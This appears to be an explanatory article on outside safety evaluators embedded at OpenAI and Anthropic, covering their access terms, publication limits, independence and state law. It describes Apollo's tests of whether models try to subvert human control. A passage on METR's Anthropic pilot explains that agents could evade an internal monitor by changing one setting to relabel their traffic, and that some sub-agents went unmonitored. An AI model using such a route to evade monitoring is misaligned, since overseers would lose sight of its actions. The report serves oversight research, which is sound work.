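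| Training data and records | — | Relevant training data; records of changes to training | — | Transcripts and monitoring records from one run | Many transcripts from earlier training and tests |
| Source code | — | — | — | — | — |
| Activations or other internals | — | — | Yes | — | — |
| Staff | Encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; others with OpenAI's involvement | — | — | — |
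| Publication | No veto | Two reports | Some findings | — | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | — | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI lists source code among the resources that assessors may receive if their evaluation needs it, but it is unclear which of the four will get it.

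METR's work at OpenAI has two parts. In the first, METR can choose what to look for and design its own experiments, but only within one training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The two organisations had agreed only provisionally to the second part, a test of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. Transluce can use some of its own tests and read raw reasoning traces. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

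The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. Much of the case for embedding evaluators is based on the risks of models the public never uses, and readers of the report won't learn what Transluce found about these models. The Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the company, will receive the full findings and can still act on them.

Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which may be the first white-box assessment of a closed frontier model by outsiders. Charnock's earlier paper on access levels said in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted such access, though a company could have arranged an earlier assessment without announcing it.

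Goodfire's status as an independent assessor is also debatable. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

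### Is this employee-like access?

Critics objected within two days. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

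Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could make it hard for an employee to raise a concern privately.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time", and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing its safety claims. These are reasonable grounds for starting small, but they don't answer the complaint that Altman had promised more. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

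Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced the work in November, described "scoped rules of access" and stressed Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The dispute intensified in December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo believes an embedded assessment under such tight limits would not be credible. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

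The warning is plausible because of what Apollo set out to assess. It is examining four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three claims are about the absence of something, so they are hard to confirm from a small part of the record. Suppose training has ten stages and exactly one rewarded models for hiding misbehaviour. If evaluators can examine only one stage and don't know which to choose, they have a 10% chance of picking the right one. The narrow scope hardly matters if they find the problem, but if they find nothing, they have learned little about the other nine stages.

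Before Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it, it must also either get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the information (an "attestation") or establish the finding independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it can confirm this itself. Without them, if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo therefore depends more on attestations when it has less access to records.

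### Does embedding produce better evidence?

The best evidence that it does comes from METR's first pilot at Anthropic, in March 2026, whose findings METR used in its Frontier Risk Report. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The monitoring covered only traffic that the software labelled as coming from Claude Code. An agent could avoid it by changing a single setting to make its traffic look as if it came from somewhere else. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

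METR also found a bug that left some agents started by other agents unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. An evaluator with only API access to the model could hardly have found either problem, because both were in the company's software, not in the model.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that being on site also lets evaluators follow up on what they find, but that a short visit limits their analysis. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and the evaluators had planned two days of work. OpenAI then agreed to further visits, for a total of six days, so that the evaluators could clarify questions and address gaps in the evidence. The evaluators also asked for a more complete set of transcripts. But they couldn't query the model involved or examine infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis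 to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both cases suggest that embedding evaluators in a company helps them understand its systems and follow up on surprises. They give no direct evidence about how embedding affects capability estimates, because the evaluators didn't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. OpenAI's four agreements are also mainly about alignment and monitoring.

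Embedding evaluators could still help with capability tests by making deeper access safer. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company doesn't need to send credentials or sensitive data over the internet if evaluators work in a secure room on company equipment. A company might therefore be more willing to provide AL3 access, which includes activations and gradients, on site than remotely.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A test may be especially hard to repeat if it depends on internal software that changes every few weeks. Few organisations can do this work, and staff who move into a developer's offices have less time to test models before release.

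For now, the OpenAI pilots mostly show what terms a developer will accept. Apollo and Transluce were still working in early December, so it is too early to judge whether they will find more than ordinary testing would have.

### What embedding does to independence

Evaluators who work in a company's offices may become friendly with its staff, or hope for a job there. They may also soften a finding because they want the company to invite them back. Employees might behave differently, for example by moving sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see.

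If companies decide case by case when to invite evaluators, they may choose times when they expect good results. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a continuous presence, which also lets evaluators check whether a company has fixed the problems they found. But evaluators who stay for years have more time to become attached to the company.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, disclosing conflicts of interest and making evaluators wait before they take a job with the developer or a competitor. The evaluators' colleagues outside the company could also review the findings. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and waiting periods. Rotating staff has a drawback, since each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

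Control over publication may matter more than friendliness, because it can affect even an evaluator determined to be critical. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly, with narrow redaction rights and a note on whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Anthropic's October terms come closer to this than Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, although the evaluator keeps editorial control under both.

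### Resident inspectors and the law

Anthropic compared its arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Certain senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Other US industries also have on-site inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and no one may slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

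The comparison with federal inspectors is useful for practical matters such as rotation and waiting periods, but it makes the AI companies look better than they should. Federal inspectors work for the government under laws that the industry must follow, while METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it.

Charnock and colleagues discuss two state laws that impose some outside scrutiny without putting government evaluators inside companies. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An embedded evaluator's findings could help a company prepare these summaries.

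Even without a resident inspector, a government could receive warnings from private evaluators. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first report serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the response is inadequate. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, they could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. METR's public report on its March pilot describes no such formal procedure, and Transluce's agreement provides for escalation only as far as the board committee. Charnock and colleagues expect reporting to government to be difficult to arrange while companies host evaluators voluntarily, because it could make them less willing to let evaluators in.
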